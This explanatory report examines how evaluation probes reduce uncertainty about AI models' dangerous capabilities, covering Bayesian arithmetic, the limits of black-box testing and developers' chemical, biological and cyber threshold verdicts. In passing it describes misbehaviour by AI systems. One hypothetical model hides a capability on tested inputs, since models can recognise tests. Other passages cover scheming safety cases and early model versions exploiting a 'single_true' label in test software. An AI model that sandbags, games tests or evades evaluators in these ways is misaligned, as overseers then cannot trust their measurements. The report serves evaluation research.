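# How additional evaluation probes reduce uncertainty about a model's dangerous capabilities

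## What are capability probes, and what are they meant to find out?

A capability probe is a task or procedure that an evaluator uses to test whether an AI model can do something dangerous, such as help make a biological weapon or break into a company's network. Much of the literature calls this an "evaluation" or "eval". Developers run probes before they release a model, and government institutes and outside firms run their own. A battery is a set of probes whose results an evaluator combines into one judgement.

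Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each tied decisions to these judgements in a published safety framework. A core part of such frameworks is the capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025), a technical report from an industry body, describes tests as having much the same purpose in every framework. They establish whether a model has any of the capabilities that the framework specified beforehand, so that the developer can decide what to do next. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) breaks the usual routine into four steps. Evaluators list the ways the system could cause harm, design stand-in tasks, or proxies, that should indicate whether the model could cause harm in those ways, and then try to get the model to do them. If it can, the developer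 acts, for instance by holding back the release.

Suppose, as a harmless example, that an evaluator wants to know whether a model can multiply two four-digit numbers without a calculator. One probe is the problem 4,817 × 3,962. A success is an outcome in which the model displays the capability, here by giving the right product. When the capability is dangerous, a success is bad news. The success rate is the long-run share of such problems that the model gets right, and a run of probes with no successes is a clean result. The evaluator might set a threshold at a success rate of nine in ten.

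A model's measured performance depends heavily on how the evaluator asks. A model that must reply at once with only a number may fail multiplication problems that it would get right if it could write out the steps. Elicitation is the attempt to get the best performance a model is capable of. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists several techniques: prompts that break a task into parts, access to tools such as a command line, picking the best of many answers, and wrapping the model in a program that lets it work in steps and revise. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

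A test can greatly understate what a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model tested on exploiting buffer overflows (flaws that let data spill past the memory set aside for it). In the first published evaluation, the model exploited 5% of them. After a second team built better software around the same model, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report model abilities, argues that a capability claim without its elicitation conditions, such as the surrounding software and the number of attempts, is a claim about a testing configuration rather than about the model.

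### Why a success weighs more than a failure

One success on a probe shows that a model has the capability, provided the success can be reproduced. Failure on every probe shows only that these probes, with this elicitation, did not bring the capability out. Successes have to be reproducible because a single one could come from luck or a grading error. A model has a one-in-four chance of guessing the answer to a multiple-choice question with four options, but almost no chance of guessing an eight-digit product.

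Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, explains why behaviour is better evidence that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A system that can tell two things apart can still act as though it can't, but a system that can't tell them apart has no way to treat them differently. Behaviour alone can therefore show that an ability is present, but it can show that one is absent only if the evaluator assumes that the model cooperated. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, observe that evaluators readily produce evidence that a model can do something but rarely produce statistically rigorous evidence that it cannot. They also find that several widely cited negative findings lacked the statistical power to support the policy claims that came with them.

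Bayes' rule puts numbers on this. Take two hypotheses, $H_1$ (the model has the capability) and $H_0$ (it does not), and a result $r$. The odds on $H_1$ are its probability divided by the probability of $H_0$, so even odds mean 50%. The rule is

$$\underbrace{\frac{P(H_1 \mid r)}{P(H_0 \mid r)}}_{\text{posterior odds}} = \underbrace{\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_0)}}_{\text{prior odds}} \times \underbrace{\frac{P(r \mid H_1)}{P(r \mid H_0)}}_{\text{likelihood ratio}}$$

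The prior odds are how likely the evaluator thought one hypothesis was relative to the other before seeing the result. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second.

Suppose the evaluator starts with a 50% probability that the model can multiply. If it can ($H_1$), it gets any given multiplication problem right 20% of the time under the elicitation in use. If it can't ($H_0$), the evaluator records a success only through a marking error, which happens 0.1% of the time. A wrong answer therefore has probability 0.8 under $H_1$ and 0.999 under $H_0$. The likelihood ratio is about 0.8, so one wrong answer lowers the probability that the model can multiply from 50% to about 44%. A right answer would have a likelihood ratio of 0.2 divided by 0.001, or 200, and would raise the probability to 99.5%.

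Kaur (2026) gives the general version in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If a procedure raises a false alarm with probability $\varepsilon$, a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model is capable by about $1/\varepsilon$. When the behaviour is rare, a clean result leaves the odds almost unchanged, because a capable model would probably have produced one too.

This holds when the question is whether a model can do something at all, but the order can reverse when the question is how often it does so. Kaur compares harm rates of 1% and 0.5% on a benchmark of 520 prompts. At 1%, one would expect about five harmful outputs, so seeing none is surprising and carries 1.4 times as much evidence as seeing a single one. A likelihood ratio compares two particular hypotheses, so a result that is weak evidence for distinguishing one pair may be strong evidence for distinguishing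 another.

### Three things an evaluator can be unsure of

Language models draw their words partly at random. If the evaluator puts 4,817 × 3,962 to the model ten times, the model may get it right on four of them. That is chance variation within one probe. But the evaluator also happened to pick that sum and not another, and a different hundred sums might have been easier. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these prediction noise and data noise, and shows that they add up exactly:

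$$\text{total variance} = \text{variance between questions} + \text{average variance within a question}$$

Two models with the same score can differ in whether their results vary between questions or between attempts at the same question. Suppose one model always gets the same half of the sums right and the other half wrong, while another gets each sum right half the time. Both score 50%. All of the first model's variance is between questions, so repeating the same sums teaches the evaluator nothing new. The second model's variance is all within questions. If the task were dangerous, this difference would matter, because an attacker who could keep retrying and could recognise a right answer would eventually get every answer from the second model but only half from the first.

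Repeating each question reduces only the noise from randomness in a model's answers. Wang describes two models that answer 50 and 52 of the same 100 true-or-false questions correctly, with no randomness in their answers. The choice of questions alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 5, so the lead of 2 isn't meaningful. The exception is a test meant to measure performance on only the questions it contains, such as a driving-theory exam with a published question list.

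Even if evaluators knew the success rate exactly, they would still not know whether success on the probes means real harm, and more probes of the same kind would not settle this. Psychologists call this problem construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is supposed to measure. The link between probe success and real harm is poorly known for chemical and biological weapons. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), studies of how AI affects actual weapons development are rare, expensive, and constrained by law and ethics. Evaluators also tend to test single tools rather than whole workflows, so it is unclear whether current tests overstate or understate the risk.

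Barnett and Thiergart point out that failure on a proxy task is reassuring only if the dangerous act requires success on that task. For example, someone who cannot multiply four-digit numbers may still keep a shop's accounts with a calculator. Success on a proxy may overstate the danger, because the model may add little to what an attacker could already do. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* therefore recommends that dangerous-capability tests measure what a model adds to the tools an actor already has.

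### Two models that no battery can expose

Probes record a model's outputs for the inputs evaluators try, but evaluators want to draw conclusions about inputs they haven't tried. *The limits of black box evaluations*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by TFD, uses two hypothetical models to show that probe results alone cannot support those conclusions.

One model is a look-up table that holds only the output the evaluator observed for each input in the battery. In the multiplication example, the table gets every problem in the battery right but cannot multiply. The other model returns the observed wrong answers for inputs in the battery and multiplies correctly for all other inputs. Its results show no sign of the capability, even though the model has it in full. Since either kind of model can be built to pair any input with any output, no pattern of results on the battery can prove that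 a model has the capability or that it lacks it.

Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, proves a formal version of this for an evaluator who sees a model's answers only on inputs that its developer may also have had. If two models agree on every tested input and differ everywhere else, the evaluator sees identical results and must give both the same verdict. For example, there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers. If the battery contains 1,000 of them, and one model is always right on the rest while the other is always wrong, their true success rates differ by almost 100 percentage points. Any single estimate is then off by nearly 50 points or more for at least one of them. The observed results are equally probable under both models, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 and, by Bayes' rule, the posterior odds equal the prior odds, however long the battery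 is. Any confidence the evaluator has that the model is not a look-up table must therefore come from something other than the probes.

Memorising is not always a fault. Talwar imagines a transit agency testing a chatbot. The evaluator should ask "How much is a monthly pass?" even if the training data contained the question many times, because passengers will ask it constantly. When a small number of inputs accounts for nearly all use, a model that has memorised the answers will perform well in practice. When use is more varied, the evaluator can test the model on fresh random samples. If the evaluator draws new sums at random from all 81 million after the developer has finished the model, the table fails almost at once. The number of draws needed for an estimate of a given accuracy does not depend on how many sums there are.

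Random sampling works because it justifies assuming that the tested inputs represent the untested ones. But nobody can sample at random from the requests that future attackers will make, and a mismatch between test inputs and real ones can make test results misleading even if the model does not behave deceptively. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow and whose owner lives where it snows all the time. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of test inputs triggers the bad behaviour, the chance that $m$ independent tests all miss it is $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. If snow is the trigger and one test scene in a thousand is snowy, the chance that a hundred tests all miss it is about 90%. Srivastava proves that while this chance stays high, every method of estimating the risk in use from such tests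 has a large expected error in the worst case.

TFD agrees that no real model is a look-up table, and calls both examples deliberately unrealistic, but asks how anyone knows this. If the reason is that models have generalised well before, that is only another set of test results. Good performance on a second collection of inputs after training on a first is not, by itself, evidence about a third. The switch is also more realistic than the table, since models can sometimes recognise a test. Stated this simply, the argument would count equally against load tests on bridges, but engineers can answer it because they can use a theory of steel to work out which untested loads resemble the tested ones. Evaluators of language models have much less to go on. They most often assume, usually without saying so, that probes are exchangeable, meaning that the order or labelling of the results makes no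 difference to what one believes.

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the same point in 2024 to argue that regulators should require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. Outside experts would check the justifications. Without that, in their view, nobody should infer anything about a model's capabilities beyond the specific tests. For existing models, they named three assumptions: that the evaluators have thought of all the relevant routes to harm, that the proxies are valid, and that the elicitation was adequate. They thought developers might be able to defend these assumptions for human misuse, because evaluators can have advantages that attackers lack, such as versions of the model without safety training. They saw no clear way to defend them for systems that might cause harm on their own initiative.

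They also proposed that development should stop when the justifications fall short. That is a policy judgement about how much risk to accept, and a reader can reject it but still agree that the assumptions should be stated. Developers do not always state these assumptions. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, to show that a model lacked the abilities needed for scheming, which means covertly working against its developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found that the safety case relied almost entirely on behavioural tests and gave no argument for why such tests were enough.

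## How do developers choose their probes and reach a verdict?

Most of what outsiders know about a developer's probes comes from system cards, the documents that developers publish with new models to describe how they tested them. Staff begin with a threat model, an account of who might use the model to do harm and which steps would be hardest for them. They choose probes that bear on those steps and run them on several snapshots of the model from different points in its training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April, describes how that company then reaches a verdict from the scores and expert reports. Subject experts write up their findings, colleagues comment on them, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer decides.

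The chemical and biological battery for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, is a good case to follow from start to finish. It appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, which came out on 1 September.

### Anthropic's two thresholds and its battery

A model meets Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain and then use a known chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It meets the higher threshold, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new weapon of that kind. In Anthropic's example, a well-resourced team that would normally have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists could do the whole job with the model instead.

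Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1. As a precaution, it had already treated weaker models as passing, and it did the same with Mythos 5.1. The matching safeguards were in place, so little depended on the CB-1 results, and the open question was whether the model passed CB-2.

Anthropic used three sorts of evidence. In red teaming, experts and non-experts acted as attackers and judged how much the model helped them. In a tabletop exercise, teams of biologists planned a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Anthropic also ran five automated evaluations, each with a threshold above which it would call the result notable. For the red teaming, the tabletop exercise and several of the CB-1 scores, it used an earlier "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the safeguards that make the released version refuse harmful requests.

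| Automated evaluation | Threshold | Mark for a notable result | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long planning tasks in virology | CB-1 | Above 0.80 on each | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | CB-1 | Experts' average of 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Getting past the screening of DNA orders | CB-1 | All five criteria for all ten targets | All five for one target |
| Modelling and designing RNA sequences | CB-2 | 75th percentile of human participants; a second mark at the best participant | Above the first mark |
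| Predicting which variants of a harmless virus will assemble | CB-2 | Better than a simple use of an existing protein model | Above the mark |

Mythos 5.1 reached a mark on every evaluation except DNA screening, which Anthropic trusts least. The automatic grader can reject designs that might work and accept designs that would not, and Anthropic intends to stop using it. The score of 0.81 is so close to the 0.80 mark that another set of runs might have fallen short. But the model did well on both CB-2 evaluations. On the RNA task, Anthropic compared it with 57 leading people in the US job market for machine learning in biology and concluded that it matched the best of them.

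Anthropic regards both CB-2 evaluations as "necessary but insufficient" indicators. A model that could replace a world-leading specialist should do well on them, but a model that couldn't might also do well. Anthropic therefore did not base its CB-2 verdict on a simple count of the automated results, which could easily have led to the opposite verdict.

Bayes' rule shows how much a necessary test can add. Suppose a CB-2 model would almost certainly pass, and a model short of CB-2 would pass with probability $q$. A pass then multiplies the odds of CB-2 by about $1/q$, so the odds double if $q$ is 0.5 but rise by only about a tenth if $q$ is 0.9. Anthropic gives no estimate of $q$. Its previous top model, Mythos 5, predicted RNA results about as well, and Anthropic had judged it to be below CB-2, which suggests that $q$ is high. However, Anthropic had also called the Mythos 5 verdict "a much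 less clear judgment than for previous models". If that verdict was wrong, the Mythos 5 result is not evidence that $q$ is high.

### What the experts reported

The expert red teamers rated each scenario they had developed with the model for uplift, meaning how much the model adds to what a person could do without it. The scale ran from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that a world-leading expert might offer). Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert (a 3), and a third gave it a 0. The biology experts' median was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time, and those who had also tested Mythos 5 rated the new model as equal or worse.

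The three chemists disagreed widely, with ratings from 0 to 3 on a five-point scale. If the first two ratings are read as 3s, the median is 3 and the mean is 2. One could also argue for using the highest rating, since the aim is to find the most the model can do. Anthropic used the highest score across snapshots when it reported automated results for Mythos Preview, but neither card has a rule for experts who disagree. The 0 could reflect a poorly chosen scenario, clumsy prompting or a real gap in the model's chemistry, and three ratings are too few to tell which.

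No expert has yet rated a model at 4, and this finding does not depend on how the scores are averaged. If a 4 counts as a success, the panel recorded no successes. How strong that evidence is depends on how often experts would give a 4 to a model that deserved one. To do so, they would have to draw a rare insight out of the model within the session and recognise it.

The tabletop exercise, by contrast, gave evidence that the model had crossed CB-2, at least for planning on paper. Anthropic ran it with Frontier Design Group and gave five PhD-level biologists 16 hours, each with help from someone skilled in using language models. Two teams had a plant disease specialist and three had a general microbiologist. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell their work from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every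 measure. This counts towards CB-2 because the threshold is about doing without scarce specialists. Seven of the nine participants also rated the task as impossible without the model.

The exercise's failure to find a clear advantage for specialists is only weak evidence that they keep none, because only five teams took part. Any of ten pairs of teams could have taken the top two places, so even if both specialist teams had beaten all three generalist teams, luck alone would produce that result one time in ten. Since no result could have favoured the specialists more, the exercise could not have given strong evidence that they keep an advantage.

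Anthropic also asked its STEM Fellows to take part in red teaming for the first time. The model contributed a good deal to their designs, but the plans had large practical gaps and were only marginally feasible. The fellows found they needed their own subject knowledge to ask questions that got useful answers.

### The written judgement and its outside review

Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 because of four weaknesses. The model rarely had new ideas and tended to produce the same design however people prompted it. It went along with a user's framing and played down practical obstacles until someone challenged it. It sometimes misreported the findings of real papers. It also gave unhedged estimates and made plans that ignored stated limits, such as laboratory space.

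The card reports that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while users who didn't know how carried the errors forward. A team that still needs a specialist to check the model has not replaced the specialist. This is a reasonable basis for the verdict, and it explains why strong scores on narrow tasks were not enough to decide it.

The argument depends on the weaknesses coming from the model rather than from how people tested it. Anthropic found that better prompts and supporting software reduced the failures somewhat, but the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained. It also suspects that the helpful-only version shows the weaknesses more strongly than the released model, which it says modestly lowers its confidence. The tabletop result is harder to reconcile with this argument. Generalists using the model produced plans that graders could hardly distinguish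 from specialists' plans. Anthropic reports this a few pages before the verdict but doesn't explain how much weight it gave the result.

Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 the same expanded restrictions on sensitive biology research that it had given Mythos 5, without declaring that either model had crossed CB-2. A mistaken verdict would matter less because those restrictions were already in place.

Outside reviewers of the published evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2, but they had concerns about how Anthropic reached that verdict. It relies heavily on the opinions of possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom judged the chemistry. The reviewers also questioned whether the model had a large enough computing budget for the RNA task. Their main complaint was that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks, although it had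 given outside testers access for other risks. They wanted a third party to see the unpublished data, ask follow-up questions and publish its own conclusion.

More experts would reduce the uncertainty about how a typical expert would rate the model. A separate problem is that the company that wants to release the model also chooses the experts and interprets what they say. An outside assessor would address this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from SecureBio, a nonprofit that ran its own biological tests on the model before release. This addresses the problem only in part, because OpenAI still made the threshold judgement.

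Anthropic replaced Mythos 5.1 within ten weeks, announcing Mythos 5.2 on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The company again judged that the model had not crossed the higher threshold.

### From ruling thresholds out to judging overall risk

Anthropic's verdicts used to be simpler. Under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, it had to decide whether each model required the safeguards of a particular level. Staff therefore cared whether a test could "rule out" or "rule in" a threshold. Any model above the threshold should pass a rule-out test, so a failure puts the model below it. Only a model above the threshold could pass a rule-in test. A failure is generally weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, but a good rule-out test is an exception because a capable model would almost never fail it.

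Rule-out tests stop being useful once models pass them. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had reached the top of many of the company's most concrete, objectively scored tests. It acknowledged that its judgements of capability increasingly relied instead on noisy performance trends and subjective reports from staff who used the model.

Anthropic had adopted the third version of its policy that February. The company must still address whether a model has crossed each threshold, but it must now say more about the overall risk, which also depends on the safeguards and on how people could misuse the model. Regular Risk Reports cover all of Anthropic's models together, and each new system card describes what the latest model changes.

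A capable model behind strong safeguards may be less dangerous than a weaker one with none, and a yes-or-no verdict on capability cannot express that. Such a verdict also seems more precise than it is when the evidence is mixed. But outsiders can check whether a model failed a stated rule-out test, and they have no comparable way to check an overall judgement that risk is low. For known weapons, Anthropic called the remaining risk "very low but not negligible" with Mythos Preview and "low, but still not negligible" with Mythos 5.1. It gave no number for either, so a reader cannot tell how far the estimate moved.

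The threshold has also changed. In April, CB-2 referred to a model that could "significantly help" moderately resourced teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic conceded that, on a very literal reading, many models already did so by making people more productive, and said it would probably revise the wording. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the policy changes, and the September card has the version about replacing scarce experts. Anthropic was already comparing Mythos Preview with a world-leading expert, so the change in practice is smaller than the new wording suggests. Still, anyone who wants to treat a series of "not crossed" verdicts as repeated evidence should check that they all used the same threshold.

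Anthropic may also skip uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a task with a model's help, for models that do not push the frontier. These trials take far longer than automated tests, and for such models the results are unlikely to change Anthropic's assessment. This is an informal judgment about the value of another probe, which decision theory can make exact. But someone must first decide that a model doesn't push the frontier, probably from the faster tests. If those tests miss a new ability, Anthropic would have no reason to run the trial that might have found it.

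### How OpenAI's verdict on Astra changed

OpenAI judged that Astra, which it released in September 2026 as GPT-6 Astra, did cross a threshold. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) of every severity level in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. The second is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

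On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It cited a few days of internal tests and the views of experts, but gave no scores. It then paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Uncertainty was enough to trigger the pause, so the burden of proof was on showing that the model was below the threshold.

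OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) followed on 1 September with a firm verdict that Astra was Critical, the first of the company's models to reach that level. OpenAI said that several results together had led it to this conclusion but didn't rank them, so some may have contributed very little. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model had memorized some of the flaws from its training data. The company therefore built a second version from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on this version than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days during the test.

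The expert-led tests probably influenced the verdict most, because they matched the wording of the threshold most closely. OpenAI's security experts had Astra try to attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised for safety and checked the results but could not offer ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra broke into the operating system within 12 hours. A strict reader might count the request to adapt the browser attack as human intervention, though it gave Astra no technical help.

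The external results were more mixed. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, gave Astra 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of its attacks used zero-days. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the top category. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* adds that most of the medium and hard challenges also went unsolved.

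How far these results conflict depends on how one reads the threshold. If the question is whether Astra can break into a hardened system at all, its two successes in OpenAI's tests show that it can, regardless of its failures elsewhere. But the first condition refers to "many" systems, so how often Astra succeeds also matters, and the failures in Irregular's tests count. OpenAI published both sets of results without explaining how it reconciled them. The more cautious verdict was easy to defend, since a mistake in that direction would lead to some unnecessary safeguards and delay.

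### Where the line goes

OpenAI set numerical "indicative thresholds" for its biology probes. Four tests relate to the Critical level, and in all four the model has to predict the results of laboratory experiments. Astra missed the threshold on each. It scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600 on one, 0.40 against 0.60 on another, and 0.45 against 0.75 on a third. On the fourth, where lower is better, its best score was 12.58 and the threshold was 9.40.

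The marks depend on judgement as much as Anthropic's expert ratings do. OpenAI wrote that setting a threshold was difficult for three of them, and it drew on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. The test with the mark of 0.600 is close to one that Anthropic used. Dyno Therapeutics developed both, and both involve identifying which variants of a harmless virus will assemble well. Anthropic counted a model as notable if it could beat a simple use of an existing protein model. That protein model scores 0.288 in OpenAI's version, and Astra beat it easily, so its result would have counted as notable under a rule like Anthropic's, but it still fell below OpenAI's mark. Scores on the two versions can't be compared directly, because OpenAI gave the model 5,000 worked examples and Anthropic gave none.

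OpenAI also retired two older biology tests. It dropped one because early versions of the model had worked out that each question had exactly one right answer, from a label in the test software that contained the phrase "single_true". It dropped the other, which used a computer model to grade answers, because it worried that a better score might mean only that Astra had learned to copy the grader's mistakes. Like Anthropic, OpenAI now prefers unpublished experimental data, which a model cannot have memorised.

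### Alerts and intermediate warning levels

Google requires less proof from each test, because an alert is a reason to investigate and need not show that the model is dangerous. The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "alert thresholds" below the capability levels that could lead to severe harm. These thresholds are meant to trigger an alert if a model might reach one of those levels before the next full assessment. Staff then judge how close the model is and draw up a response. If they decide that it is still far away and the risk is acceptable, they may update the alert threshold. This avoids constant false alarms, but it also lets the company change the threshold after a model has reached it.

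Something like this might help with a problem in the verdicts on novel weapons. Showing that a model has crossed CB-2 requires evidence that it could help develop a weapon from beginning to end, which no one can ethically test, whereas an evaluator can argue that it hasn't just by pointing to one part of the process where it seems weak. Evidence from proxies can always look suggestive but incomplete, so honest evaluators will tend to conclude "not crossed". The company may add safeguards anyway, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, but at its own discretion and without having committed to a trigger beforehand.

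One proposal is to keep CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and add warning levels between them. Each warning level would be tied to a particular bottleneck and to something a company can measure, such as how long people take to finish a task with the model or how much human correction its work needs. The company would commit in advance to safeguards for each level. If a model reached a warning level, the company would have to justify not acting.

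This would make decisions easier for outsiders to follow and leave less room to reinterpret results after seeing them. Somebody would still have to judge how little correction should cause worry, and OpenAI's trouble with its indicative thresholds suggests that experts would find this hard. Describing the Mythos 5.1 verdict as resting on a single missing piece is also unfair, since Anthropic named four weaknesses. But the proposal is right that a capable model with several weaknesses currently gets the same formal answer on CB-2 as a harmless one.

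Google introduced lower "Tracked Capability Levels" in April, before the proposal appeared. For biological and similar weapons, this level covers a model that creates a material risk of attacks causing significant but not severe harm. This intermediate level is as hard to test for as the higher one, because Google defines it by the harm that might follow. The proposal would instead define its levels by test results.

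### The missing probabilities

None of the companies gives a prior, a likelihood or a rule for combining results that disagree. Google acknowledges in its framework that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. Anthropic describes its uncertainty in words. Readers can see the companies' evidence and decisions, but can't work out how strongly the evidence supports each decision.

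A rough calculation shows why this matters for Mythos 5.1. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 30% probability that the model meets CB-2, and a model short of CB-2 would show the four weaknesses 90% of the time. If a CB-2 model would show them only 10% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1 to 9 and the probability falls to about 5%. But the small panel and the awkward helpful-only version might make a CB-2 model show them 45% of the time, in which case the ratio is 1 to 2 and the probability falls only to about 18%.

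Both evaluators could write that the model probably does not cross the threshold. But they would disagree about whether to pay for more experts, and perhaps about whether to release the model without further safeguards. Neither could say whether Anthropic's standard had been met, because the company has not stated how probable a crossing must be before it treats the threshold as crossed.

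## How much does one more independent probe show?

An evaluator deciding whether to run another probe needs to know how much the result could change the assessment. The simplest calculation uses the binomial model, which assumes that every probe has the same probability $p$ of success and that no result affects any other. Real probes often share a template or a subject and so carry less information than the same number of independent ones, which makes the binomial model's estimates a best case.

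Each probe has a chance of $1-p$ of producing no success and, as with the snowy test scenes, these chances multiply:

$$P(\text{clean result}) = (1-p)^n$$

Suppose a model can solve one hacking task in twenty, so $p$ is 5%. It would fail ten such tasks in a row 60% of the time, but it would fail 59 in a row just under 5% of the time.

The evaluator doesn't know $p$, and so has to run the formula backwards. After a clean result, the usual method is to find the success rate at which that result would have had only a 5% chance. Setting $(1-p)^n$ equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound:

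$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation is the "rule of three". It works because $(1-p)^n$ is close to $e^{-np}$ when $p$ is small, and $e^{-3}$ is about 0.05.

| Clean probes so far | 95% upper bound on $p$ | Fall in the bound from one more clean probe |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 2.0 points |
| 59 | 5.0% | 0.08 points |
| 118 | 2.5% | 0.02 points |
| 299 | 1.0% | 0.003 points |

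Halving the upper bound on the success rate takes twice as many clean probes, so each further probe lowers it by less. But every clean probe counts equally in a comparison between two fixed success rates. If the rate is either 5% or zero, each clean probe multiplies the odds on 5% by 0.95, whether it is the first or the 300th. The bound falls more slowly because, once 59 clean probes have made 5% implausible, the evaluator is trying to rule out smaller rates, and each clean probe is weaker evidence against those.

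The "95%" means that, whatever the true success rate is, the method gives a bound below it at most 5% of the time. To say there is a 95% probability that this particular model's success rate is below the bound, an evaluator would need a prior. With a prior that treats all success rates as equally likely, the bound after 59 clean probes would be almost the same, at 4.9%.

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which describes a protocol for automated evaluation, gives a good example of how to report a clean result. A test on 20 components that should not have set off an alarm produced no false alarms, which puts the upper bound on the false-alarm rate at 13.9%. This is below the 20% tolerance fixed beforehand, so the protocol passed. The paper claims only that the rate is below this bound for components sampled in the same way, and gives no guarantee for kinds of component that were not tested.

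Tests of dangerous capabilities can be just as small. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that the model completed one simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. It never completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control systems. AISI doesn't say how many times the model tried Cooling Tower. If it also tried ten times, the upper bound on its success rate was 26%.

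AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model then completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, so it had probably improved. But the Cooling Tower results alone are weak evidence of that. If both versions had the same success rate and made ten attempts each, and there were three successes in total, all three would come from the newer version about one time in ten. AISI had also warned against reading much into the earlier version's failure, because that version got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the simulation, which did not necessarily mean it was weak at attacking industrial systems.

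### Where a clean result stops being useful

Kaur asks how much a clean result should shift belief between two particular success rates. Under $H_1$ the model succeeds at a worrying rate $p$, and under $H_0$ at a lower rate $rp$. Kaur sets $r$ to one half because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is then

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^n \approx e^{-np(1-r)}$$

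For 520 probes and a worrying rate of 0.1%, it comes to 0.77. An evaluator who started at 50% would end at about 44%.

To reduce the likelihood ratio to a target $\tau$, an evaluator needs about $\ln(1/\tau)$ divided by $p(1-r)$ probes. If the success rate is ten times lower, the evaluator needs ten times as many. Any limit on the number of probes therefore sets a minimum success rate below which a clean result can't reach the target. Kaur assumes that no one could feasibly run more than 100,000 probes. With that many, a clean result can halve the odds only if the worrying rate is at least about 1.4 in 100,000, and can cut them to a tenth only if it is at least 4.6 in 100,000. Kaur does not claim that any category of weapons risk falls below this minimum, because the true rates are disputed and mostly unmeasured.

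The table gives the number of clean, independent probes that Kaur calculates for several claims, with $r$ at one half.

| Claim | $p$ = 1% | $p$ = 0.1% | $p$ = 0.01% | $p$ = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The odds on the worrying rate have halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model at the worrying rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds have fallen to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
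| The odds have fallen to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

An evaluator can always state the upper bound, however few the probes. Which of the stronger claims is needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a regulator thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts from even odds on the worrying rate, it should release the model only once those odds fall to 1 to 100 (the last row).

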